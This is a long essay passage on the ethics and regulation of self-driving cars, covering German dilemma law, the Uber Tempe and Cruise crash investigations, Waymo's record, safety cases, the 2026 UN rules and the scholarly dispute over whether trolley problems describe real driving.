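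The commission's division of work is better evidence than a page count of whether dilemmas displaced other subjects. One of its five working groups dealt with unavoidable harm. The others dealt with data, the interaction between people and machines, ethical questions beyond road traffic, and responsibility for software and infrastructure. Their subjects are well represented in the code. Drivers must always be able to tell whether they or the system is in control, the system should almost never have to hand over control abruptly, and in an emergency it must reach a safe condition by itself. Even Rule 8 ends with a practical proposal for an independent public agency to collect the lessons of accidents systematically. However, the full commission met only five times, and its report does not record how much of that time it spent on dilemmas.

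### From code to statute

In March 2021 the German government sent parliament a bill to allow vehicles without drivers on public roads within approved areas. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021) became law that July, almost unchanged. It lists ten things that a vehicle's technical equipment must be able to do. The second is to obey traffic law and to have an accident-avoidance system that meets these conditions:

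1. Its design aims to avoid and reduce harm.
2. If it cannot avoid harming one thing or another, it takes account of their importance and gives human life the highest priority.
3. If it cannot avoid endangering one human life or another, it provides for "keine weitere Gewichtung anhand persönlicher Merkmale" (no further weighting by personal characteristics).

The federal government credited the ethics commission with these conditions. It explained that a law could not settle individual dilemmas in advance, because any list of them would have gaps, and that a general rule would better set limits for programmers. It left out some of the most contested parts of the commission's code, including the ban on offsetting victims and a rule that people who create traffic risks must not sacrifice those who are not involved. The clause excludes certain reasons for a choice without specifying which choice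 to make. A car that had to hit either one person or five could apparently consider the numbers, since the number of people is not a personal characteristic, but the clause does not require it to.

The simplest way for a manufacturer to comply is to keep age, sex and similar attributes out of the software that compares possible victims. The car may still need to recognise children, because a child is more likely to run into the road. The wording does not seem to prevent the car from slowing down for that reason.

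A year later, the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr issued implementing rules, the *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), that turned the clause into a sequence of engineering tasks. A vehicle must detect the people, animals and objects around it, predict how they will move, weigh the risks to all of them within the limits set by the statute, and then carry out a suitable manoeuvre, such as braking or swerving. When predicting, it must assume that other moving vehicles can brake at up to 10 metres per second squared.

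That number affects how far an automated car must stay behind the vehicle in front. At 50 kilometres per hour, a vehicle braking that hard stops in just under 10 metres. An automated car behind it that takes half a second to react, and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, needs almost 21 metres, so it has to stay at least 11 metres back. At that distance, it will not have to choose between hitting the vehicle in front and swerving towards somebody else.

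The application requires much more paperwork than NHTSA's tick boxes. A manufacturer has to file an operating manual, safety and cybersecurity plans, a description of the vehicle's functions, a catalogue of test scenarios, and evidence that the vehicle can handle conditions that tests cannot reproduce. The Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt, the federal motor transport authority, examines the application and can demand access to the software. An inspector could therefore look for a line of code that ranks people by age, although a similar bias in a trained neural network would be much harder to find. The authority must revoke the permit if the vehicles no longer meet the requirements.

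German law contains the clearest dilemma rule of the period, and it also imposes engineering duties far more demanding than any in the American guidance. Considering the trolley problem evidently did not stop German lawmakers from regulating radio links and system failures.

### The European Commission and the UK

In September 2020 an expert group advising the European Commission published 20 recommendations on the ethics of automated vehicles. Only one was specifically about dilemmas, although the group's chairman was Jean-François Bonnefon, whose surveys had done much to make the crash dilemma famous. The group accepted that it might be impossible to regulate a vehicle's exact behaviour in an unavoidable crash. It considered that behaviour acceptable if it followed from how the vehicle distributes risk all the time, with the aim of making roads safer and protecting different kinds of road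 user more equally.

A manufacturer following this advice would need to measure how much risk its cars impose on pedestrians, cyclists and passengers over many ordinary journeys, then adjust driving behavior such as speed and passing distance. Test drives and simulations can supply the data for this demanding statistical task, but nobody can collect much data on runaway cars that must hit one of two groups of people. None of the recommendations had legal force, and most of the others concerned topics such as road testing, privacy, explainable software and liability.

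The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, official bodies that recommend legal reforms, also focused on everyday conflicts. In a consultation that began in 2018, they asked whether an automated car should be allowed to mount the pavement to let an ambulance through, exceed the speed limit, or edge through pedestrians who would not clear the road. They also asked whether developers should have to publish their ethics policies, including any value they placed on human lives.

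Their final report, in January 2022, recommended that a developer seeking authorisation submit a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use) and assess the vehicle's effects on different groups of people. It did not prescribe a choice between victims. To assess those effects properly, a developer would have to check, for example, whether the vehicle's sensors detect wheelchair users and people with dark skin as reliably as everyone else. The German clause forbids a car to weigh people by their characteristics in an unavoidable crash, but a car that is slower to detect some people puts them at greater risk on every journey. Developers can test for that before the car goes on the road.

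## 2018 to 2026: What crash investigations found, and the turn to safety cases

Six months after NHTSA dropped ethics from its guidance, a self-driving car killed a pedestrian for the first time. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit Elaine Herzberg, 49, at 39 miles per hour as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's own automated driving system (hardware and software that performs the whole driving task, at least in some conditions). Uber was still developing the system and relied on an operator in the driver's seat to step in when it failed.

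The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents but cannot issue rules, investigated the case for 20 months. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), includes a record of what the software registered in the last seconds before the collision.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What the software took her for | Where it expected her to go |
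|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | 45 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | 45 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | 45 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Nowhere, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | 45 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
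| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The software used the labels to predict movement. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would continue along its lane, and it treated an unknown object as stationary. It also used an object's earlier positions, but discarded them whenever the label changed. At a normal walking pace of about 4.5 feet per second, Herzberg would have crossed a whole lane in three seconds, and a few successive positions would have shown where she was going. But each time her label changed, the software treated her as an object that had just appeared. It never labelled her a pedestrian, and Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

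### The missing safeguards in Tempe

The software detected 1.2 seconds before impact that a collision was imminent, but it was programmed to wait one second before braking. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. During the delay, the car was supposed to check the hazard while the operator took over, but it did not warn her. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if that could still prevent the crash. Otherwise, it would sound an alarm and begin to slow down gently, as it did 0.2 seconds before impact.

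Hard braking would still have helped when the delay began, with the car about 73 feet from the pedestrian. If the car had immediately braked at 7 metres per second squared, the most that Uber allowed, it would have hit her at about 17 miles per hour. But Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 metres per second cubed, so the car needed 1.4 seconds (7 ÷ 5) to reach that rate and had only 1.2 seconds before impact.

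The Volvo had left the factory with its own emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Uber's system switched it off because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes could not rank conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its braking on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, and its simulation assumed perfect sensors, but a British test with a real car and a motorised dummy also found that the factory system would avoid the collision or greatly reduce the impact speed. After the crash, Uber moved its radars to another frequency and left Volvo's braking on.

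The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and had looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down again six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start reacting in time to prevent the crash, and named the operator's inattention as the probable cause.

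NTSB also examined how Uber ran its testing, because people are very bad at watching a machine that rarely fails. Until the autumn before the crash, Uber had put two people in each car. It then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. It had cameras pointing at its operators but seldom checked the footage. The checks it made between April 2017 and February 2018 caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy. Uber had no safety division and no dedicated safety manager. In James Reason's Swiss cheese model, accidents happen when weaknesses in several layers of defense line up, and Uber had created several of these weaknesses itself.

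Nothing in this sequence resembles a trolley problem. The software never identified the woman in the road as a person, and it did not choose between her life and anyone else's. The nearest thing to a moral trade-off was the one-second delay, which increased the risk of hitting a real obstacle in order to reduce violent reactions to false alarms. But Uber made that choice in advance, for every journey, and whether it was sensible depended on how often false alarms occurred and whether operators were watching.

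The crash meets one condition for displacement, that people knew or could have known of the failure. Uber's cars had driven the route some 50,000 times, its operators routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks, and Uber trained them with dummies that crossed the same way. But there is no sign that the trolley problem caused the neglect. Uber removed safeguards because of radar interference and false alarms, and because it wanted to test more cars.

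NTSB also criticised Arizona for letting companies test without a safety-focused application, and NHTSA for guidance that included no way to judge whether a developer's precautions were adequate. NTSB recommended that NHTSA make the voluntary self-assessments compulsory and evaluate them. Uber published its first self-assessment in November 2018, nearly eight months after Herzberg died.

### San Francisco, October 2023

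On 2 October 2023, a car with no operator inside ran over a woman in San Francisco and dragged her about 20 feet. The car belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). Cruise (2024) released two investigations it had commissioned, one by the engineering consultancy Exponent into the crash and the other by the law firm Quinn Emanuel into what the company had told officials.

She had entered a crosswalk against the signal, walked across the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the next one, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. A human driver in a Nissan hit her at about 22 miles per hour without braking, threw her into the path of the Cruise car and drove off. The Cruise car hit her 2.9 seconds later, at 18.6 miles per hour.

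Exponent concluded that the car might not have been able to avoid her even if it had reacted to the first collision, and that a reasonable human driver probably couldn't have either. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, was more critical. His *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) cited a calculation in Exponent's own analysis showing that the car would have avoided contact if it had braked as soon as she landed in the lane. She was then 21.5 feet away. A car travelling at 18.4 miles per hour and braking at 7 metres per second squared stops in about 16 feet, which would have left roughly a fifth of a second to react, too little for a person but possible for a computer. Koopman also noted that the car had sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 miles per hour while she was still walking across its lane, because the software predicted that she would be gone by the time it got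 there.

After the collision, the software used its latest tracking of whatever it had hit to work out where the impact had occurred. The woman was so close to the front of the car that its lidar could detect only her raised leg, and the software registered a side impact. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop. After a side impact, the car was supposed to pull over to the outermost lane. It was already there, but because of an error in its map, the software did not accept the spot as a stopping place. After standing still for less than a tenth of a second, the car set off again with the woman underneath, although one of its cameras had her feet and lower legs in view throughout. It reached 7.7 miles per hour before her body's resistance made a wheel slip, which triggered another stop.

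The car was moving to reach a minimal risk condition, which NHTSA had recommended in 2016 for vehicles that develop a fault. Getting out of traffic is usually sensible, and San Francisco had complained about stranded robotaxis blocking its streets. Koopman suggested that these complaints may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars move on quickly. In this case, the best action was to stay stopped and wait a few seconds for the remote assistance staff, who were connected to the car before it finished moving. Exponent agreed that an alert human driver would have been aware of the impact and would not have driven on without looking.

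Some Cruise staff thought the event was too far-fetched to plan for. According to Koopman, they used the phrase "insane hypothetical" when discussing whether the car could have tracked a pedestrian in such a crash. Safety engineers also need to imagine unlikely events, which complicates the complaint against invented scenarios. Cruise could usefully have asked what the car does if it loses track of somebody it may just have hit. That question is hypothetical too, but it doesn't involve choosing between victims, and engineers can answer it with a design change and test the result.

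Cruise's response to the crash made things much worse for the company. By the next morning more than 100 employees knew about the dragging, but executives were focused on correcting news stories that had left out the Nissan. They showed journalists a clip that ended before the dragging. In meetings with NHTSA and the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), they tried to play the full video over a poor internet connection and did not mention the dragging aloud. Two written reports to NHTSA also omitted it. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and the company later recalled 950 cars, lost its chief executive and laid off about a quarter of its staff.

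Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but said the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead them. The firm had not interviewed the regulators. Bryant Walker Smith (2024) noted soon after the report's publication that the firm's clients included both Cruise and GM, and that the report did not cover GM's internal discussions. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence NHTSA's investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis the following month.

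### Waymo's good average and recurring faults

Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving car project, became the largest American robotaxi operator. Its recent failures have mostly been in recognising ordinary objects and obeying ordinary traffic rules. In May 2025 it recalled some 1,200 cars because a software fault could cause them to hit chains, gates and similar barriers. That autumn NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a school bus that had stopped with its lights flashing. The school district in Austin, Texas, counted at least 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses, some after a software update meant to prevent it. Waymo issued another recall in December.

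Construction sites were the next problem. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered a closed section of Highway 101 near San Francisco (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Another tried to get past highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. The DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" and "recurring incursions" into work zones (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). Waymo replied that the Highway 101 incident had involved no collisions or injuries, but it paused freeway driving everywhere, including in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. By the end of the month it had issued two more safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet (Carscoops, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, November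 2026).

Waymo's overall record is nonetheless very good. By Waymo's count, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Over that distance they were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to a company analysis that Fortune covered in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026). The figure includes crashes regardless of fault. The distance is close to the 300 million miles that Smith thought necessary in 2012 to show that driverless cars have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers, although he assumed no fatal crashes over that distance.

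IIHS, a research body funded by insurers, reached a somewhat lower figure than Waymo's. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people normally report to the police. That figure covers a different type of crash and an earlier period, so it does not correct Waymo's. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) put the sample at about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, and noted that Waymo's rate in Austin was higher than that of human drivers. The study relied on Waymo for its mileage. No other major operator volunteers that figure, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026), so nobody can do the same calculation for Waymo's competitors.

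A car can have a low crash rate and still have a dangerous fault. Passing a stopped school bus rarely causes a collision, so a car could do it many times without affecting its injury statistics, even though it could eventually hit a child. Regulators therefore need a way to examine how a car will handle a school bus or a closed lane before enough people have been hurt to show up in the data.

### How a safety case works

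The safety case, which the British law commissions had recommended in 2022, is meant to provide this. The developer starts with a claim about a particular system in a particular setting, breaks it into smaller claims, and keeps dividing those until there is evidence to support each one. The developer also has to explain why the smaller claims together establish the larger one.

Suppose that Uber had needed to defend the claim that its car would not hit people crossing away from a crosswalk on the Tempe route at 45 miles per hour. It might have divided the claim like this:

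- The sensors detect a person early enough for the car to stop.
- The software allows for the possibility that the person will keep walking, even if it is unsure what it has detected.
- The car brakes in time.
- If any of this fails, an independent safeguard prevents the collision or makes it less severe.

The evidence for detection would have looked adequate, because the radar picked up Herzberg from about 350 feet and the car needed only about 135 feet to stop, even with Uber's limits on braking. The claim about prediction would have failed, because the software did not account for people crossing there. Uber could not have supported the last claim either, because it had switched off Volvo's braking, removed the second operator and rarely checked what the remaining one was doing. A competent reviewer would have had good reason to refuse permission before any crash.

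It is much easier to write the right list after an accident. Developers also write their own safety cases and want them to succeed, so a safety case is worth little unless someone outside the project tries to find flaws in it. After a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and that the people preparing it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe.

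### The 2026 UN regulations

On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems. A manufacturer must show that its system poses no unreasonable risk and is at least as safe as a competent human driver (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The Cruise crash suggests that this comparison could be demanding. If Exponent was right, the car did no worse than a good driver in the first impact, but it clearly failed the standard when it drove on.

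The forum adopted two versions, a UN Regulation and a Global Technical Regulation, to suit countries with different systems of vehicle certification. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the Japanese official who presented the drafts said they relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks. A manufacturer can train for a fixed test, but a pass mark is easier to enforce than a safety case, which needs an assessor who understands the argument.

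Under these requirements, a manufacturer must run a safety management system, which auditors examine. This roughly means assigning people to find hazards, control them and check that the controls still work, for as long as the vehicles are in use. Uber had almost no such system in 2018, and told the NTSB after the crash that it would need four or five years to build one fully.

The manufacturer then supports its safety case with simulations, track tests and trials on real roads. Simulations are cheap and can repeat a rare event thousands of times, but a simulation in which the sensors always detect pedestrians perfectly would have concealed the fault in Uber's software. The rules therefore require both virtual and physical tests to meet what UN News, in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, called "strict credibility criteria". Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs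 suggests judging the coverage of a safety case by road environments, driving skills, types of scenario and traffic rules together, since none of these is enough by itself. Assessors can choose their own tests to check the manufacturer's claims, including tests at or beyond the limits of the conditions the system is designed for. If the car has a collision during testing, the manufacturer must find the root cause and, if the system contributed, show that it has dealt with the problem before approval.

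After approval, manufacturers must monitor their vehicles in service, record safety data on board and report serious occurrences. Under the draft guidance, whether a performance problem amounts to an unreasonable risk depends on how often it arises and how severe it is. Repeated illegal passing of school buses would seem an obvious candidate, even if no bus passenger had yet been hurt. Authorities rely on companies for much of this information, and Cruise's conduct shows that this is a weakness.

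None of these accounts of the rules mentions a choice between victims. A summary could easily leave out a clause as short as the one in German law, so the accounts show only that officials and reporters did not think dilemmas worth describing. The session reports do record one question about whose safety should count. In May 2026 the group Sentient Futures proposed adding animals to the definition of "other road user". The experts replied that the draft already listed animal behaviour among the things a car must handle, and some asked whether a car would have to respond to insects. They agreed to discuss the matter again in July.

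## 2016 to 2026: The dispute over whether trolley cases describe driving

In 2016, as the Moral Machine collected its first answers, the transport engineer Noah Goodall in Virginia and the philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids in the Netherlands separately questioned whether its dilemmas had much to do with driving. In *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2016), Goodall worried that if the public came to see the trolley problem as the only ethical question about driverless cars, critics could dismiss all research on the subject because the trolley problem is unrealistic. Nyholm and Smids thought that academics and journalists were drawing the comparison too casually.

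### Certain deaths and cars that cannot stop

Goodall described a car approaching a tunnel when a child runs into the road from behind a rock. In the usual version, the car must either hit the child or swerve into the tunnel entrance, killing the car's occupant. A real car could swerve as far as possible without touching the wall, and the child might move just enough to survive. The trolley problem excludes this option because it offers only two actions, each certain to kill.

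A car also has incomplete information about what is happening now. In Goodall's example, it estimates a 90% chance that there is a pedestrian on the pavement ahead, a 70% chance that she will run into the road, and a 98% chance that its blind spot is clear. If these estimates are independent, there is a 63% chance that somebody is about to run out (0.9 × 0.7) and a 2% chance that changing lanes will cause a different collision. The car still can't select an action until somebody has put a number on how bad each collision would be.

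Nyholm and Smids also objected that trolley cases leave out responsibility. Nyholm recalls that students often ask whether they would go to jail for pushing a man off a bridge to stop a trolley, and their teachers tell them to set that question aside. Nobody can set it aside after a real crash. The philosophers Antti Kauppinen and Frances Kamm added that everyone on the tracks is equally innocent, whereas a reckless driver who causes an emergency might fairly bear more of the risk. Existing rules already cover some of these issues. According to Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), a Stanford researcher argued that applying the social contract that already governs driving would essentially solve the trolley problem.

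The dilemmas also require a strange kind of car, with too little control to stop but enough to choose whom it hits. Johannes Himmelreich, a philosopher who worked with automotive engineers at Stanford, argued in 2018 that a car going too fast to avoid a crash would also be going too fast to make a meaningful choice about the crash. Rebecca Davnall argued the following year that if the brakes work and somebody is within stopping distance, braking hard in a straight line is always safest.

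This is partly because a tyre has limited grip to share between braking and steering. If the road allows 7 metres per second squared in total, a swerve that uses 5 leaves only about 4.9 for braking (the square root of 7² − 5²), so the car hits whatever it swerves into at a higher speed. Davnall's argument assumes working brakes, but in the Moral Machine's published example the brakes had failed. The argument shows that such dilemmas should be rare but doesn't rule them out.

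In *From Driverless Dilemmas to More Practical Commonsense Tests for Automated Vehicles* (2021), Julian De Freitas and colleagues thought the dilemmas were of limited use to engineers and lawyers, but liked the idea of using awkward situations to test how a car behaves. They proposed replacing the forced choice between victims with tests of whether a car shows the common sense that examiners assume human drivers have.

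### How driving software plans

In *The folly of trolleys*, Roff (2018) examined the mathematical model she expected driverless cars to rely on, called a partially observable Markov decision process. The car cannot see the true state of the world, so it assigns a probability to each possible state. It picks the action with the highest expected total reward, counting later rewards somewhat less than immediate ones. Then it observes what happens, updates the probabilities and chooses again.

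Suppose a car estimates a 10% chance that a woman at the kerb will cross, and she then turns her head towards the road. If 80% of people about to cross do this, and 20% of those who aren't, the chance that she will cross rises to about 31% (0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.18)). The car might now slow down slightly, which barely inconveniences its passengers and leaves it more options a second later. The updated estimate summarises everything the car has observed so far. Uber's software in Tempe discarded part of that history each time it relabelled Elaine Herzberg.

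In this model, the car has no single moment of decision like the one a dilemma describes. Roff added that a car that learns from experience would have to be trained on hundreds or thousands of trolley-like cases, with someone specifying the right answers, which philosophers do not agree on. She thought engineers made the moral choices when they set the car's objectives, such as how to trade saving energy against comfort. She also worried that retailers might use driverless cars to deliver to affluent customers while neighbourhoods without a decent grocery store got nothing.

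Roff was right about where the choices are, but moving them into the objectives doesn't get rid of the comparisons that trolley cases ask about. A Google patent that Goodall discusses shows why. A car has stopped behind a truck that hides the traffic light, and it could edge into the left lane for a better view. For each thing that might go wrong, the software multiplies how bad it would be by how likely it is:

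| Event | Badness | Probability | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| An oncoming vehicle hits the car | 20,000 | 0.01% | 2 |
| The car hits a pedestrian who runs out | 100,000 | 0.001% | 1 |
| The move spoils a planned right turn | 50 | 100% | 50 |

The patent's penalties for the four other events add up to 5, so the penalty for the spoiled turn is more than six times their total. Goodall warned that the figures were only examples, but he saw an advantage in writing them down, because an investigator could check them after a crash and a regulator could demand changes. In the first two rows, hitting a pedestrian is also rated five times as bad as being hit by an oncoming vehicle. That ratio is someone's judgment about how to weigh harm to people outside the car against harm to people inside it.

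Goodall preferred this method to a strict ranking of what to avoid. The engineers Gerdes and Thornton had proposed one such ranking in 2015, in which a car tries first to avoid pedestrians and cyclists, then other vehicles, then objects. A car that followed such a ranking rigidly might accelerate for a 1% chance of missing another vehicle instead of braking and having a minor collision.

### Surveys as answer keys

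*Safety requirements vs. crashing ethically* (Lundgren, 2020) explained why engineers who need ratios like that would have difficulty getting them from the Moral Machine. Preferences between outcomes that are certain do not reliably carry over to risky ones. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed in 1979 that most people prefer a guaranteed prize of 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000, but also prefer a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. The second pair is the first with every probability divided by four. If people switch when only money is at stake, there is little reason to expect their answers about guaranteed deaths to predict what they think about small risks of injury.

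Experiments on car dilemmas suggest that trolley cases don't describe driving. In *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*, participants changed their choices when harm was probable rather than certain. The higher the driver's risk, the higher the pedestrians' risk had to be before participants would sacrifice the driver's safety, though they would do so even when the pedestrians' risk was somewhat lower than the driver's. A survey limited to certain death can't detect that threshold.

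The format of the dilemmas also affects the answers. In November 2021, researchers showed 406 people more realistic pictures than the Moral Machine's, gave some of them only 15 seconds to answer, and let everyone say that they had no preference. Participants wanted the car to swerve in 62.5% of cases and to continue in 18.6%, and had no preference in 18.9%. The Moral Machine had no such option, so it would have recorded those last answers as choices of a victim. Time pressure made people more likely to choose swerving, although 15 seconds is still far longer than a driver gets in a crash. Participants still favoured saving more lives and sparing those who obeyed the traffic lights, two preferences the Moral Machine had also found.

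Lundgren also pointed out that a car's software may not represent a scene in the terms people use. To choose between an eight-year-old girl and an 80-year-old grandmother, one of Patrick Lin's examples, a car would have to recognise both instantly. Another problem is how to use people's answers to such dilemmas in designing a car. Himmelreich had objected that trolley cases assume a top-down design, in which programmers write a rule and the car follows it. A system that learns from examples needs a great many, and Lundgren thought even the 26 million possible scenarios in the Moral Machine were too few and too unlike real traffic.

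LaCroix objected to using such surveys as benchmarks (sets of test questions with an agreed score). Three of the Moral Machine's researchers had helped propose a system that would automate ethical decisions by aggregating people's votes on dilemmas. LaCroix called it a category mistake to grade a machine against survey answers, because a moral dilemma has no right answer by design and a high score shows only that the machine agrees with the average respondent. He accepted that such a benchmark might be the best available measure for someone who thinks there are no moral facts beyond what people accept. But he objected that researchers said they were measuring ethics when they were measuring opinion, and that a company could use a high score to advertise its car as ethical.

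### What a simplified case can do

Geoff Keeling published the fullest defence, *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, online in 2019 and in print in 2020. According to Nyholm, he compared trolley cases to the ideal gas law, which describes no actual gas exactly but helps physicists understand real ones. On this view, thinking about a choice between two certain deaths helps people work out what they value, even though a car will almost never face that choice. They can then apply those values to messier situations.

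Goodall had given an example of this himself. Suppose engineers program a car to minimise total harm, and it must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. The car will hit the one with the helmet, because that rider is more likely to survive. Many people would find it unfair to punish the careful rider. Thinking through the case takes a minute and exposes a flaw in a rule that sounded reasonable, even if no car ever faces that choice.

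Keeling also answered the objections about risk and design. He argued that choosing under risk is not different enough from choosing under certainty to make trolley cases irrelevant, and that they can tell us what a car ought to do even if they don't tell engineers how to build it. Lundgren was not persuaded. He followed the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who holds that people have a right not to be exposed to risk, which others may override only under some conditions. If Hansson is right, imposing a risk raises separate moral questions, which nobody can answer by deciding what to do when deaths are certain and then multiplying by the probability.

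The comparison with gases also has a weakness. Physicists know that the ideal gas law is inaccurate at high pressures and low temperatures, and they have corrections for it. Nobody has worked out comparable corrections for turning a verdict about a runaway tram into a passing distance. The helmet example works because it is used to reject a rule, which takes only one convincing counterexample and is much easier than using trolley cases to choose a rule.

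### The statistical trolley

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan had meanwhile changed their argument. In a 2019 article in *Proceedings of the IEEE*, they accepted that an individual car might never face a trolley problem, and considered the whole fleet instead. They compared driving software to bull bars, rigid metal frames on the front of a car that protect the vehicle but make it more dangerous to pedestrians. A driver who fits one isn't choosing to kill anybody, but over many thousands of crashes bull bars shift deaths from one group to another, and European regulators restricted them for that reason. Small decisions in driving software could have the same effect across millions of trips. They called this the statistical trolley dilemma.

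Goodall (2014) had similarly argued in *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* that even a car with perfect sensors and hardware must constantly decide how to distribute risk, because it cannot predict exactly what other vehicles will do. Two years later he found an example in another Google patent, in which a car travels between a large truck and a small car. The car would keep away from the truck to minimise total harm, so over millions of miles the drivers of small cars would have slightly more crashes. One of the inventors was Chris Urmson, the head of Google's project, who had made light of the trolley problem in 2015.

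To illustrate the trade-off, suppose a driverless car is passing between a cyclist and a lorry. It can drive in the middle of the gap or 20 centimetres to either side. The fleet makes 2 billion such passes a year. All the probabilities in this example are invented.

| Position | Cyclist deaths per billion passes | Passenger deaths per billion passes | Cyclists killed per year | Passengers killed per year | Total |
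|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cm nearer the cyclist | 16 | 2 | 32 | 4 | 36 |
| Middle of the gap | 10 | 4 | 20 | 8 | 28 |
| 20 cm nearer the lorry | 6 | 7 | 12 | 14 | 26 |

Moving cars from the middle towards the lorry saves eight cyclists a year and kills six more passengers. The extra risk to one passenger on one pass is 3 in a billion, which is too small to notice. No car chooses a victim, and an investigator of any single crash would probably find nothing wrong with the car's position.

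The choice of position still implies a weight for a cyclist's death relative to a passenger's. If that weight is at least three-quarters, the best position is nearer the lorry. If it is between a third and three-quarters, the best position is the middle of the gap, and if it is below a third, the best position is nearer the cyclist. A company that centres its cars in the gap because that looks tidy has acted as if cyclists mattered less than its customers, even if nobody there thought about it. NHTSA made much the same point about cyclists in 2016.

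Even this version can mislead if readers treat the three rows as the only options, because the car could also wait behind the cyclist. If each wait lasts ten seconds and each car carries one person, the delays add up to about 5.6 million hours a year. Goodall quoted the US Department of Transportation's values at the time, which were $13.30 for an hour of travel time and $9.4 million for preventing a death. At those values, the delay costs about $74 million, so waiting would be worthwhile if it prevented eight of the 26 deaths. Goodall cautioned that such values are meant for comparing safety improvements and don't entitle anyone to kill a person by paying $9.4 million.

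Giving each person equal weight does not settle what is fair, either, because the passenger chose to ride in the car and benefits from the journey, while the cyclist has not agreed to the risk. Risk can also fall unevenly in ways that are hard to notice. Goodall described a car that keeps further back from heavy vehicles because hitting them does more damage. Such cars would hit small, cheap vehicles more often, and people on low incomes might own most of those.

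Engineers have begun to build such comparisons into software. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) compared the risk that ethical, selfish and standard planners each put on the car, third parties and vulnerable road users. Many people who disagree about trolley cases now accept that driving involves moral choices about risk. According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), Lin too came to see braking, following distances and passing cyclists as such choices.

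People also seem more generous when the question is about risk. In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel and Uhl (2024) showed a representative sample of Germans interactive pictures of ordinary traffic and asked how a driverless car should move. Participants cared about more than avoiding collisions, and were willing to take on some risk themselves to benefit other road users. In the American surveys of 2015, people had wanted cars that would put their safety ahead of others'. The two results are compatible, since it is easier to accept a slightly higher chance of a crash than certain death. Neither shows which cars people would actually buy.

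### Safety first, and the claim that the dilemma is a myth

Lundgren thought all of this should come second to deciding how safe driverless cars must be before they are allowed on the road in large numbers. How a car ought to crash matters only in the minority of crashes where it has a real choice, and not at all if the cars are too dangerous to use. He also thought driverless cars should be compared with human-driven cars fitted with the best available safety equipment, rather than with today's drivers, as is usual. About a third of human errors in crashes involve intoxication, and alcohol locks could prevent many of those without self-driving.

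This is a strong argument about priorities, but a safety requirement can leave undecided how risk is distributed. In the invented fleet, a regulator who allowed up to 30 deaths a year would approve both the middle position and the one nearer the lorry, and eight cyclists' lives would depend on which the company picked. Himmelreich made the related point in The Conversation in 2018 that "algorithms become policy" because engineers decide how every car drives. He had expected his colleagues at Stanford to discuss whom a car should kill, and recalled his surprise that they spent their lab meetings on how it should approach a crosswalk.

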